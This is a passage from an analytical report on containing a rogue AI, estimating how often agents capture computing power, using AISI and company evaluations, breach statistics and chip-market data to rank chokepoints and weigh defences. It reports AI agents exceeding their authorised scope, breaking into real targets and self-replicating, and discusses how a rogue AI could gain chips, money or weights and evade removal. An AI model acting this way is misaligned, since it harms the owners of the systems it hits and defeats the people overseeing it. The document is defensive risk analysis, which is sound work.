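AISI's exercise is the easiest to turn into a rate, because AISI published the number of runs. Agents acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. With so few events, the 95% interval is wide, from about 4.5% to 14% by the Wilson formula for proportions. The rate of lasting gains must be lower than the rate of such actions.

If no run kept computing power or money, which fits AISI's account, the estimated rate of lasting gains is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is p per run, the chance of seeing no lasting gains in 122 runs is (1 − p)^122, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/122, or 2.5%. This is the rule of three, under which the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n after n runs without an event.

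The model needs a monthly rate, so the upper limit of 2.5% per run has to be converted. If a rogue AI makes *a* attempts a month and each has a chance *p* of bringing in lasting resources, then λ = *a* × *p*. At *p* = 2.5%, eight attempts a month give λ = 0.2, the capture rate in the running example. A rogue AI with dozens of copies could make far more than eight attempts, so AISI's result can't rule out even a fairly pessimistic assumption about the capture rate.

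Ruling out low jump rates would take much larger tests. If the AI makes ten attempts a month, testers would need 1,500 runs without a lasting gain to show that λ is below 0.02. In the Pareto example, captures of more than 10,000 chips occur at a rate of 0.0008 a month, and ruling out a rate that low would take about 38,000 runs.

Both of AISI's percentages are also calculated as if the runs were independent, which they weren't. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity, and later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. The effective sample is smaller than 122, so the true uncertainty is wider than in either calculation.

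The rate also varied widely between models. Nine of the 10 cases came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 43 runs (21%, with an interval of about 11% to 35%). The other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models had no such cases in a combined 44 runs. The 8% average therefore reflects AISI's choice of models as much as the behavior of AI agents in general.

Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's rate. The main reason is probably the denominator, since AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations run without a connection. Anthropic also counted successful break-ins, whereas AISI counted attempts. A rate per run means little without knowing how many runs gave the agent an opportunity to break in.

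### Success rates when the AI tries

Another way to estimate p is to tell an AI to attack and count how often it succeeds. The self-replication experiment by Air and colleagues does this, and it measures access separately from resources. In runs where they didn't refuse, the Qwen3.5-122B-A10B agents gained full control of the target server 64% of the time but installed a working copy only 19% of the time. For the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the figures were 81% and 13%. At these rates, counting every break-in as a jump, rather than every new copy, would overstate the arrival rate by a factor of about three to six.

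The success rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33% to 15% when its refusals are counted the same way. The higher rates are suitable for modeling an AI that spreads on its own initiative, since it wouldn't refuse, while the lower ones fit cases where a person orders an unmodified model to spread.

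Copies made by copies did worse. The success rate was 9% on the second machine in the chain and 6% on the third. If each copy had one attempt, the chance of completing all three steps would be about one in a thousand. A copy that can keep trying has much better odds. At 6% per attempt, it has a better than even chance of succeeding within twelve attempts. The targets in the experiment were undefended, but real targets would have people who might notice the failed attempts.

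AISI simulated something closer to a large jump: a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder inserts malicious code into software that many organisations use. One success can reach thousands of machines at once. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of AISI's test runs, even though the targets were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did it occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to list exactly what was in scope.

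The test involved no real systems, and AISI had the model's cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's main reservation was that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation. The result measures both what Astra can do and how readily it oversteps its instructions, but it doesn't show how many machines a real attack would have captured or for how long.

In December, AISI announced results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't cut short, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Under the exact small-sample version of the rule above, 12 successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

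*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median successful GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a rogue AI with a comparable model and $10,000 a month could afford about 60 attempts, so money would hardly limit how often it tries. But a successful run only recovered an administrator's password hash, which provides access, not hardware. No human or AI team responded to the attack, and a misconfiguration let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended.

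### Why these rates don't transfer to the real world

Some test conditions make the numbers look too high. AISI's agents had a hacking goal and no cyber safeguards, and a faulty prompt told some of them that they could complete the task only by going beyond its intended scope. OpenAI points out that AISI's prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as off limits, while AISI acknowledges that it didn't specifically tell the agents to avoid the open internet or social engineering. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found.

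For a rogue AI, though, the missing safeguards make the tests more realistic. Developers run many of these safeguards on their own servers, so a stolen model on rented chips would run without them. A rogue AI could also make attempts for months, whereas AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert. The tested agents broke into systems to solve a puzzle, not to collect hardware, so their failure to keep any resources is weak evidence that an AI trying to gain them would also fail.

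Models also change before anyone can collect enough incidents to estimate a rate. Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks at nearly five times Sol's rate, and it succeeded on Zero Energy every time, which Sol never did. A rate based on incidents from the first half of 2026 would mostly describe models that newer ones have since overtaken. Pooling incidents from several generations gives a larger sample, but the average may not fit any model in use.

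Newer models may not be more dangerous in every respect. In Anthropic's three incidents, the newest model was the only one that stopped after recognising a real target, though three incidents aren't enough to establish a trend. In OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, whereas AISI ranked them the other way round. The two organisations tested different tasks, and their disagreement suggests that how often a model oversteps depends heavily on the task. λ depends on both skill and alignment, because more skilled models are more likely to succeed when they make an attempt and better-aligned models make fewer attempts.

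Selective disclosure is the hardest bias to correct. In most of these cases, the public learned what happened because an AI company examined its own records and chose to publish. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse only July 7 to 13. That period excludes the agents' earlier break-in on June 26 and their control of a cluster on July 19. OpenAI's own report describes both events, but neither received the same independent analysis.

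Many smaller cases may never have become public. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may be investigating tens of thousands of agent breaches. This claim is second-hand, and the figure is not a count of confirmed breaches. If it is even roughly right, we can infer almost nothing about the total number from the handful of published incidents, though most of the unpublished ones would presumably be minor.

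The published incidents still provide a useful lower limit. They show that agents can obtain administrator access to clusters, that one success can help others, and that victims often fail to notice. An analyst can reasonably give λ a range that covers at least a factor of ten and check whether the choice of defence changes within that range.

### Records, losses and stolen coins

The incidents are even weaker evidence about the size of jumps. They involved 41 servers, 15 systems and one application, and none of these is a count of AI chips. Attacks directed by people can be larger. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* cites the security firm GreyNoise on an AI-assisted campaign that compromised at least 440 installations of a printing program at 395 organisations. These captures count as a single jump because they came from one campaign against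 the same program. All those print servers together might be unable to run a large AI model.

Researchers have much more data on older kinds of cybercrime, and most of it points to heavy tails, though they disagree about which kind. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, fitted a power law (Pareto) distribution to the number of people affected when organisations lost personal data. They found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. A distribution with an exponent below one has no finite mean, so the average breach size keeps growing as more data comes in.

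Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found that the sizes of breaches in a public dataset followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over the previous decade, though a few enormous cases had created the impression of growth. A few large AI incidents in one summer could create the same false impression.

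On a graph with logarithmic scales, the tail of a power law is a straight line, while a lognormal curves downwards. The lognormal can look nearly straight over one or two powers of ten, so both distributions may fit the same data well. But they give different probabilities for cases larger than any observed, and the danger threshold lies in that range.

In the running example, site sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a median of 178 chips, and 6.3% of sites exceed 1,000. A lognormal distribution with the same median and the same share above 1,000 would look almost identical to defenders who had seen a few dozen captures. But under the lognormal, about 1 site in 5,600 exceeds 10,000 chips, compared with 1 in 250 under the Pareto. With 12 captures expected in five years, the chance of at least one that large is 0.2% under the lognormal and 4.7% under the Pareto. If the Pareto exponent were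 0.7, as in Maillart and Sornette's data, the chance would be 38%.

Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, modelled everyday financial losses separately from extreme ones. This avoids forcing one curve to fit both small and large events, but leaves fewer cases for estimating the tail. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*, kept the power law but cut it off at a maximum of about 200 million records, which they expected to grow by half in five years. Before the end of 2016, Yahoo had disclosed one breach of 500 million accounts and another of a billion. A maximum inferred from past incidents is a weak basis for safety, although for chips the size of the largest cluster sets a physical limit.

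Breached records are a poor stand-in for computing power, because a single server with no AI chips can hold a hundred million records. Stolen money is a better one, since a rogue AI could spend it on hardware. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $3.4 billion in thefts in 2025, including about $1.5 billion from a single theft at the exchange Bybit. When one theft makes up more than two fifths of a year's total, the average is a poor guide to the size of the next one.

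Renting 10,000 H100s at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $15 million a month, so the Bybit money would cover more than eight years. But the thieves were human, and they had to launder the money afterwards. An AI would also have to find providers willing to rent it thousands of chips without checking who was paying. The size distribution of thefts is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on an AI's gains than to a forecast of them.

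### Twenty incidents and one exponent

Suppose defenders eventually have a proper record of 20 captures, all of at least 100 chips, and know that the Pareto form is right. The standard estimate of its exponent is

α = n / Σ ln(xi/100),

where n is the number of captures and xi is the size of each one in chips. The formula takes the average of how far the captures exceed the minimum on a logarithmic scale, then inverts it. A few very large captures raise the average and so lower the exponent, which makes the tail heavier.

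The standard error is about α/√n. If the estimate is 1.2, then with 20 captures the error is 1.2/√20, or 0.27. Moving the exponent up and down by that much, with captures still arriving at 0.2 a month, has a large effect:

| Exponent | Chance that a capture exceeds 10,000 chips | Chance of at least one in 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0.11% | 1.4% |
| 1.20 | 0.40% | 4.7% |
| 0.93 | 1.4% | 15% |

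The true exponent would lie outside this range about one time in three. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from about 0.73 to 1.78, which corresponds to a five-year chance between 0.3% and 34%. Uncertainty about the arrival rate λ matters much less. With 20 captures, λ has a standard error of about 22%, which alone would move the five-year chance from 4.7% only to between 3.6% and 5.7%.

Defenders would need 80 captures to halve the error in the exponent, and collecting them would take 33 years at one capture every five months. Even then, the one-standard-error range would run from 2.5% to 8.5%.

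A single missing incident can also change the answer. Suppose one of the 20 captures involved 10,000 chips and the victim kept it secret. The estimate from the other 19 would be 1.58 instead of 1.2, and the five-year chance would appear to be 0.8%.

The opposite error arises if small incidents go unreported. If the chance that an incident becomes public grows with its size to the power 0.3, so that a capture ten times larger is twice as likely to become public, a true exponent of 1.5 looks like 1.2. Analysts can reduce this error by using only incidents so large that almost nobody could hide them, but this leaves even fewer incidents to study.

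Uncertainty about the exponent raises the expected danger. In the table, lowering the exponent by 0.27 raises the five-year chance by about 10 percentage points, while raising it by the same amount lowers the chance by only about 3. Averaging over all plausible exponents, with a standard prior that favours no particular scale, gives a five-year chance of about 8%. Defenders with data on only these 20 incidents should plan for that figure instead of 4.7%.

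All of these calculations extrapolate from captures of a few hundred chips to captures of more than 10,000. Defenders could avoid most of this extrapolation by listing the sites that hold that many chips and asking how an AI might get into each.

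## Find the places where a large jump could occur

Defenders can start by listing the assets that could give a rogue AI a large jump. For each asset, they estimate the expected number of losses per month and the chance that any one loss exceeds the gap between the AI's current holdings and the danger threshold. They multiply the two to get the monthly rate of losses large enough to cross the threshold, then rank the assets by that rate.

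In the Pareto version of the running example, the AI holds 720 H100-equivalents on average, so the gap to 10,000 is 9,280. A loss matters only if it is large enough to close that gap and the AI keeps the hardware long enough to use it. If half of the losses at AI companies' clusters were large enough, and the owners failed to retake the chips quickly in 30% of those cases, the chance that a loss there meets both conditions would be 15%.

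The figures below are invented. They add up to 0.2 losses a month and about 0.0008 threshold-size losses a month, as in the running example.

| Asset class | Losses per month | Chance that a loss exceeds the gap | Threshold-size losses per month | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' clusters | 0.002 | 15% | 0.00030 | 38% |
| Cloud providers' administrative systems | 0.001 | 30% | 0.00030 | 38% |
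| Large stores of money or cryptocurrency | 0.017 | 0.5% | 0.000085 | 11% |
| Widely used software repositories | 0.02 | 0.3% | 0.000060 | 8% |
| Rental and retail chip market | 0.16 | 0.03% | 0.000048 | 6% |

Together these give a 4.7% chance of a threshold-size loss within five years. Company clusters and cloud systems account for only 1.5% of the losses but three quarters of the risk. Defenders who ranked by frequency would put the chip market first, where a loss means renting or selling the AI at least 100 chips at once. (Smaller purchases are already part of the growth rate g.)

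The ranking is sensitive to errors in the estimates. If the chance for stores of money were 5% instead of 0.5%, the total would double and that row would move to the top, with 55% of the new total. It is safer to give each estimate a range and to trust a high rank only if it holds for most values in the range.

Defenders could also count the same chips twice. Amazon owns the data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Anthropic uses it, so the chips there could appear under both the first and second classes. Defenders can avoid this by assigning each possible loss to the system whose failure would cause it. An administrative system that controls six sites, for example, gets one entry with the combined size of all six.

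A stolen model weights file adds no chips but can raise the growth rate, so it needs a different calculation. Suppose a leak permanently raises g from 0.15 to 0.35 a month, so that a foothold that began with 100 chips and was shrinking starts to grow at 0.10 a month. The foothold would pass 10,000 chips within five years if the leak came in the first seven months. If such leaks come once in 500 months on average, the chance of one that early is 1.4%, close to the 1.8% for company clusters over the same five years. The true figure would probably be higher, because a leak also lets other people start new footholds.

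### Four conditions for a chokepoint

A high rank alone doesn't make a place a chokepoint. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It carries much of the total risk. A place with 2% of the threshold-size losses doesn't deserve special treatment, however easy it is to protect.
2. Defenders can identify it beforehand. A weights file sits in known locations. Algorithmic insights, the know-how behind better AI systems, do not. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.
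3. Few substitutes exist. Otherwise a blocked AI can try somewhere else.
4. Protection is feasible, at a cost in money and lost productivity that the owner will accept.

Nobody has measured these conditions for rogue AI, so every entry in this table is a judgement.

| Asset class | Much of the risk? | Identifiable? | Few substitutes? | Protection feasible? | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
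| AI companies' clusters and weights | Probably | Yes | Partly | Yes, at high cost | Yes |
| Cloud providers' administrative systems | Probably | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, the clearest case |
| Widely used software repositories | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Partly | Borderline |
| Rental and retail chip market | Probably not | Only large orders | No | Only for large orders | No |
| Large stores of money or cryptocurrency | Unclear | Only the largest | No | Partly | No |

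### How many sites hold 10,000 chips?

For *AI Data Centers*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates the size of 99 sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The largest by computing power is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, followed by the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with about 1,019,000.

Colossus 2 therefore caps what a rogue AI could gain from one site, but the cap is nearly 150 times the danger threshold. Under the running example's Pareto distribution, only about one in 400 captures above 10,000 chips would exceed the cap, so it barely changes the probability of crossing the threshold. The cap is also rising, with the record for a single site doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

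Every tracked site operating in Epoch's June 2026 data was above the threshold. The smallest, at Sines in Portugal, had about 32,000 H100-equivalents. Many untracked sites must be above it too. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that a site generally needs to be heading for about 100 megawatts of computing hardware to be included, and that smaller ones are harder to find. At the chip-to-power ratios of the three largest sites, 10,000 H100-equivalents need only 8 to 13 megawatts. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's tally, lists several clusters in this range, including 24,000 chips at the cloud company Voltage Park and 23,536 in the German supercomputer JUPITER.

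The world's supply of chips limits how many such sites can exist. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, so at most 1,600 sites could have held 10,000 each. The real number must have been much lower, because the largest sites hold hundreds of thousands and many chips sit in small clusters. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it then tracked held 44% of the world's AI computing power. A reasonable guess is that several hundred sites are above the threshold. All of them could be listed, but there are too many to protect every one to the highest standard.

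A rogue AI wouldn't need a whole site, since 10,000 chips are less than 1% of Colossus 2. The number of chips a single compromised account can use matters more than the size of the site. If owners divided their clusters so that no account could control more than a few thousand chips, even a very large data centre would produce only small jumps. In the running example, limiting any one capture to 10,000 chips reduced the five-year crossing probability from 5.1% to about 0.5%. Dividing clusters could bring much of that benefit without making any data centre smaller, as long as the AI couldn't move between divisions.

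### Company clusters and model weights

AI developers have far more computing power than the threshold requires. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers each used between 0.6 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the most, and 10,000 chips would have been about 0.6% of its total. A rogue deployment of that size might look like an ordinary research project unless somebody checked. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of their hardware, so its security depends partly on the companies that own it.

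The best-known framework for protecting developers comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it also identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

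*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology) lists its four parts as cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security. Insider security is especially relevant here because an AI that goes rogue inside its developer already has some of the access that an outside thief would have to gain. Thiergart and colleagues are writing the standard for AI data centres, so it should help protect chips as well as weights.

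The standard is at an early stage. Its first revision came out in May 2026, after the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed a national sprint towards SL5. Developers still have to adopt it, and outsiders would need a way to verify that they have. Thiergart and colleagues want standards that preserve productivity. This is sensible because researchers tend to find ways around controls that slow them down.

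A rogue AI could replace model weights more easily than a large cluster of chips. If it can't steal a frontier model, it can wait for a comparable open-weight one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model trails the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. If that gap persists, protecting a model's weights gives defenders about half a year before anyone can download something comparable. This may be enough time to fix many vulnerabilities, but it doesn't remove the threat. A cluster of 10,000 chips has no free equivalent, which is the main reason to count company clusters as chokepoints, even if it's doubtful that weights alone would qualify.

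### Cloud providers and their customers

Cloud providers' administrative systems come closest to meeting all four conditions. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by then, so the five owned an average of 2.8 million each, almost twice the size of Colossus 2. If one administrative system covered a company's whole fleet, a rogue AI that took it over could gain more computing power in one jump than any single site holds.

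Owners can make such a loss less likely by requiring a second person to approve very large allocations, and can limit its size by giving each site its own administrators. These are ordinary security practices, and a provider can apply them in a few systems instead of thousands of accounts. But owners outside the five held about 29%, or 5.8 million H100-equivalents, which is 580 times the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* includes Chinese companies, smaller cloud companies and a broad "Other" category among these owners. Not all of their chips are for rent, but one provider with weak security could still be enough for a large jump.

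Customer checks protect against a different loss, in which a provider unknowingly rents chips to a rogue AI. The idea comes from "know your customer" rules in banking. Lawfare explains that many countries require banks to vet their customers and report suspicious transactions. A cloud provider with the same duty would verify who is renting its chips. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, supports the idea and notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed such rules.

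The most advanced related bill in the United States is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on January 12, 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it would let the Commerce Department regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled technology through cloud services. The bill would not itself set up customer checks, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expected in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that providers would need to verify customers more carefully to comply. The bill still needed Senate approval and the President's signature, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress on July 30.

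The bill mainly addresses access by countries such as China. A rogue AI could use an account in an American name, which checks on foreign customers alone would miss. A better rule for containment would depend on the size of the order, with light checks on a customer who wants eight chips and a thorough investigation of one who wants 5,000. Providers would also have to notice when many small accounts belong to the same customer.

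### Chip location checks

Location checks are meant to show where a chip is after its sale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes them as part of "compute security", which means reliably knowing where high-end AI chips are and keeping smuggled ones away from dangerous groups. It also calls for governments to monitor shipments and keep inventories.

One way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Slow networks can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated a delay-based method on H100s.

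The US Chip Security Act would require location verification on advanced chips before export. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to an indictment the week before, in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. By mid-July, the bill was likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

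Chip smuggling is large enough to matter. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 75,000 chips. These chips presumably have human owners, but nobody outside that trade knows exactly where they are, so defenders would struggle to remove a rogue AI running on them.

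The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could make chips less secure. This objection is serious for containment, because a flaw in a feature that every new chip shares could let an attacker compromise many chips at once. The objection is weaker if the feature can only answer timing messages and cannot control the chip.

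Even a perfect location check has limited value against the largest jumps. If a rogue AI captured part of a data centre, the chips would still be where their owner had installed them, so the check would not detect the capture. Location checks mainly help defenders find hardware that has left the legitimate market. In the model, they do more to raise the removal rate and slow growth than to prevent the capture of a cluster.

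### Can defenders lock down legitimate computing power?

People who study rogue AI disagree about whether defenders could stop it from buying or renting chips. Some think defenders could, arguing that crime is hard to prevent but purchases of computing power are relatively easy to block, because a chip seller or cloud provider can refuse a customer. They also argue that a larger rogue AI would be easier to detect because it would use more hardware and do more work, both of which would leave traces.

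Sceptics reply that too many chips are already untracked. Gaming cards and data-centre chips are scattered around the world, and many sellers do little to check who their customers are. One participant in the debate had just rented three servers, each with eight H100s, without any identity check. Countries that wanted AI business could also keep their rules lax. A small installation uses little power, so the authorities might never find it. Insurgent groups and criminal hacking networks have often survived expensive campaigns to eliminate them.

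The two sides are closer than they first appear. The sceptics accept that the world could keep rogue AIs out of most of the chip supply. They claim that a complete shutdown would be difficult, not that a rogue AI would get 5% of all chips. Five percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 is 800,000, or 80 times the danger threshold, so an AI could fall far short of competing with legitimate companies and still be very hard to contain.

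Stopping large purchases therefore matters more for finding chokepoints than stopping every purchase. The three rented servers held 24 chips. An AI would need 1,250 such servers to reach 10,000 chips, and defenders would have many chances to notice and remove some while it was collecting the rest. The largest models also don't fit on a single eight-chip server, which makes the smallest rentals less useful to the most capable AIs.

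On this evidence, defenders probably can't control small purchases, but they have a reasonable chance of controlling orders for thousands of chips. The market as a whole therefore contributes smooth growth, which belongs in g. A provider willing to rent 10,000 chips to an unverified customer is an exception and should have its own entry in the ranking.

### Repositories and stores of money

A widely used software repository is easy to identify, and its operators can protect it by verifying who publishes software, scanning new releases and quickly removing malicious ones. It is uncertain how much of the risk comes from such repositories. One bad release can reach many machines at once, but few of them have AI chips. If one machine in a hundred had a single H100-equivalent, a release would have to run on a million machines to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents. The malicious package in Anthropic's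 incident ran on only 15 machines.

That ratio could be very different for software that runs mainly on AI servers. A repository used mostly by data centres might be a chokepoint even if a general one with far more users is not. Defenders should rank repositories by how much AI hardware their software reaches, not by downloads. Nobody has published such a ranking, so the "borderline" entry in the table could change in either direction.

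In theory, money is easier to convert into chips, and a theft as large as the one at Bybit would pay the rent on 10,000 H100s for years. But stores of money fail the condition about substitutes, because far more exchanges, funds and company accounts hold one month's rent (about $15 million) than there are data centres with 10,000 chips. Protecting the largest few stores is worthwhile for their owners, but a thief would still have many smaller targets.

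A rogue AI also has to buy chips to turn stolen money into hardware. Few sellers can supply 10,000 chips at once, and an order that large is hard to overlook. Checks on very large orders would therefore protect against stolen funds from any source, including sources that defenders didn't anticipate.

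## Divide effort between slowing growth and guarding chokepoints

Defenders with a limited budget can remove rogue chips faster, or they can protect the few systems that could give a rogue AI 10,000 chips at once. The better choice depends mostly on whether an AI with fewer chips makes fewer captures. The running example has two versions, one for each case. In both, site sizes follow the Pareto distribution with a mean of 600 chips, so about 1 capture in 250 exceeds the danger threshold, and holdings shrink at a rate of 0.10 a month between captures.

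In case A, the AI captures a site every five months on average, however many chips it has. In case B, the capture rate rises by 0.0001 a month for each chip, so an AI with 100 chips captures a site every 100 months on average, and an AI with 2,000 chips captures one every five months.

### Case A: captures don't depend on size

In case A, the AI makes about 12 captures in 60 months, and the chance that at least one exceeds 10,000 chips is 4.7%. Doubling the net decay rate to 0.20 leaves that chance unchanged, because the AI still makes 12 captures from the same range of sites. Halving the arrival rate lowers it to 2.4%. Protecting every site above the threshold prevents the AI from crossing it in a single capture, but leaves about a 0.5% chance of crossing it through a run of smaller ones.

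To halve arrivals, defenders would have to prevent six captures in five years, nearly all of them at sites too small to matter for this risk. Protecting the large sites focuses effort on the main source of the risk, much as isolating likely superspreaders does in an epidemic.

### Case B: captures grow with size

In case B, slowing growth also prevents captures. Write v for captures per chip per month (0.0001), d for the net decay rate (0.10), m for the mean site size (600) and R0 for the foothold (100). One chip at the start becomes exp(−dt) chips after t months, which adds up to 1/d, or 10 chip-months, over the life of the outbreak. The foothold therefore leads to vR0/d = 0.1 captures. Each capture brings in m new chips, which lead to vm/d = 0.6 more. If N is the expected total, then

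N = (v/d)R0 + (v/d)m × N,

which gives

N = (v/d)R0 / (1 − (v/d)m) = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

Multiplying by the 0.00398 chance that a capture exceeds 10,000 chips gives 0.0010 expected threshold-size jumps.

The two rates appear only as the ratio v/d. If both doubled, the AI would make the same captures in the same order, but twice as fast. Doubling d therefore has the same effect as halving v. Either change gives N = 0.05/0.7 = 0.071 and cuts the expected number of threshold-size jumps to 0.00028. This equivalence is exact only over the whole life of an outbreak, but within 60 months both changes still cut the expected number from 0.0009 to about 0.00028.

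These figures are expected numbers of jumps. The chance of at least one jump is lower, about 0.06% at first and 0.02% after either change, because an AI that has captured one huge site tends to capture more.

| Change | Case A: chance of a threshold-size jump in 60 months | Case B: expected threshold-size jumps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0.0010 |
| Double the net decay rate | 4.7% | 0.00028 |
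| Halve arrivals | 2.4% | 0.00028 |
| Protect sites that carry three quarters of the threshold-size risk | 1.2% | 0.00017 |
| Protect every site above 10,000 chips | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the columns is partly due to the chosen rates, since the 100-chip AI starts with 20 times as many captures a month in case A. But if case A also started at 0.01 captures a month, it would still produce 0.0024 threshold-size jumps on average in 60 months, more than twice the case B figure, and faster removal would prevent none of them.

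Doubling the net decay rate and halving arrivals have equal effects but may take different amounts of effort. Because the rogue AI grows at a rate of 0.15, doubling the net decay rate means raising the removal rate from 0.25 to 0.35, a 40% increase. Halving arrivals means preventing half of all captures. If each percentage change took about the same effort, increasing removal would be the better choice in case B.

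Case B also has a threshold at a net decay rate of 0.06, where each capture leads on average to one more and the expected total has no limit. A drop in the removal rate from 0.25 to 0.21 is enough to reach it. Protecting every site above 10,000 chips lowers the threshold, because the remaining captures bring in only 361 chips each on average. The removal rate could then fall to about 0.19 before captures became self-sustaining.

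### Which case is more realistic?

Case A applies if a single copy can exploit any opportunity that arises, such as a leaked password, or if attempts are so cheap that even a small AI can try every worthwhile target. A successful run in AISI's simulated company network cost $168, so the second condition is plausible for targets of similar difficulty.

Case B applies if searching is the bottleneck, as it might be in long attacks on well-defended sites, especially if each attack needs days of work by many copies. Even then, the number of captures would stop rising once the copies began to search the same networks.

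Evaluators could help distinguish the cases by running the same hacking exercise with ten agents and then with a hundred. If the larger group breaks into ten times as many simulated systems, case B is a good approximation. If it finds the same few weaknesses sooner, case A is closer. Until someone runs this test, protecting large sites is the safer use of any money left after funding basic removal, because it works in both cases.

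### Does only prevention reach the tail?

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a stronger conclusion with a similar model. The two Federal Reserve researchers study harm from the ordinary use of AI agents that work for banks and other institutions and share one underlying model. In their setup, harmful actions occur as random jumps, while background conditions such as adversarial pressure vary continuously. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative.

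Its three levers act on different parts of the jump process:

- Review intercepts harmful actions, so it reduces how often jumps arrive.
- Reversibility undoes part of the damage, so it shrinks the jumps that someone can undo.
- Prevention takes a dangerous ability away from the agent, so it limits how large an irreversible jump can be.

For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee derive a floor on expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases. With some of their symbols changed, the floor is

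F = wθ(1 − p)Λ/(1 − τ) + μ.

Here w is the fraction of agents exposed to a shared failure, θ is the size of the catastrophe, p is the strength of prevention and Λ is the rate of shared catastrophes. The worst cases are the top 1 − τ of outcomes, and μ is the average catastrophic harm from separate failures. If w = 1, θ = 100, Λ = 0.01 and τ = 0.95, the first term is 20. Prevention at p = 0.5 cuts it to 10. Review and reversibility don't appear in the formula, so increasing them doesn't lower the floor.

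They don't appear because Nagaraj and Lee assume that review cannot intercept the irreversible act. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this assumption needs defending for each system, and that review can partly replace prevention if it has some probability of blocking the act. Halving Λ in the formula also cuts the first term to 10, so anything that makes catastrophes rarer reduces the tail risk. Segmentation does too, by reducing w. The formula therefore supports "prevention or less exposure" rather than prevention alone.

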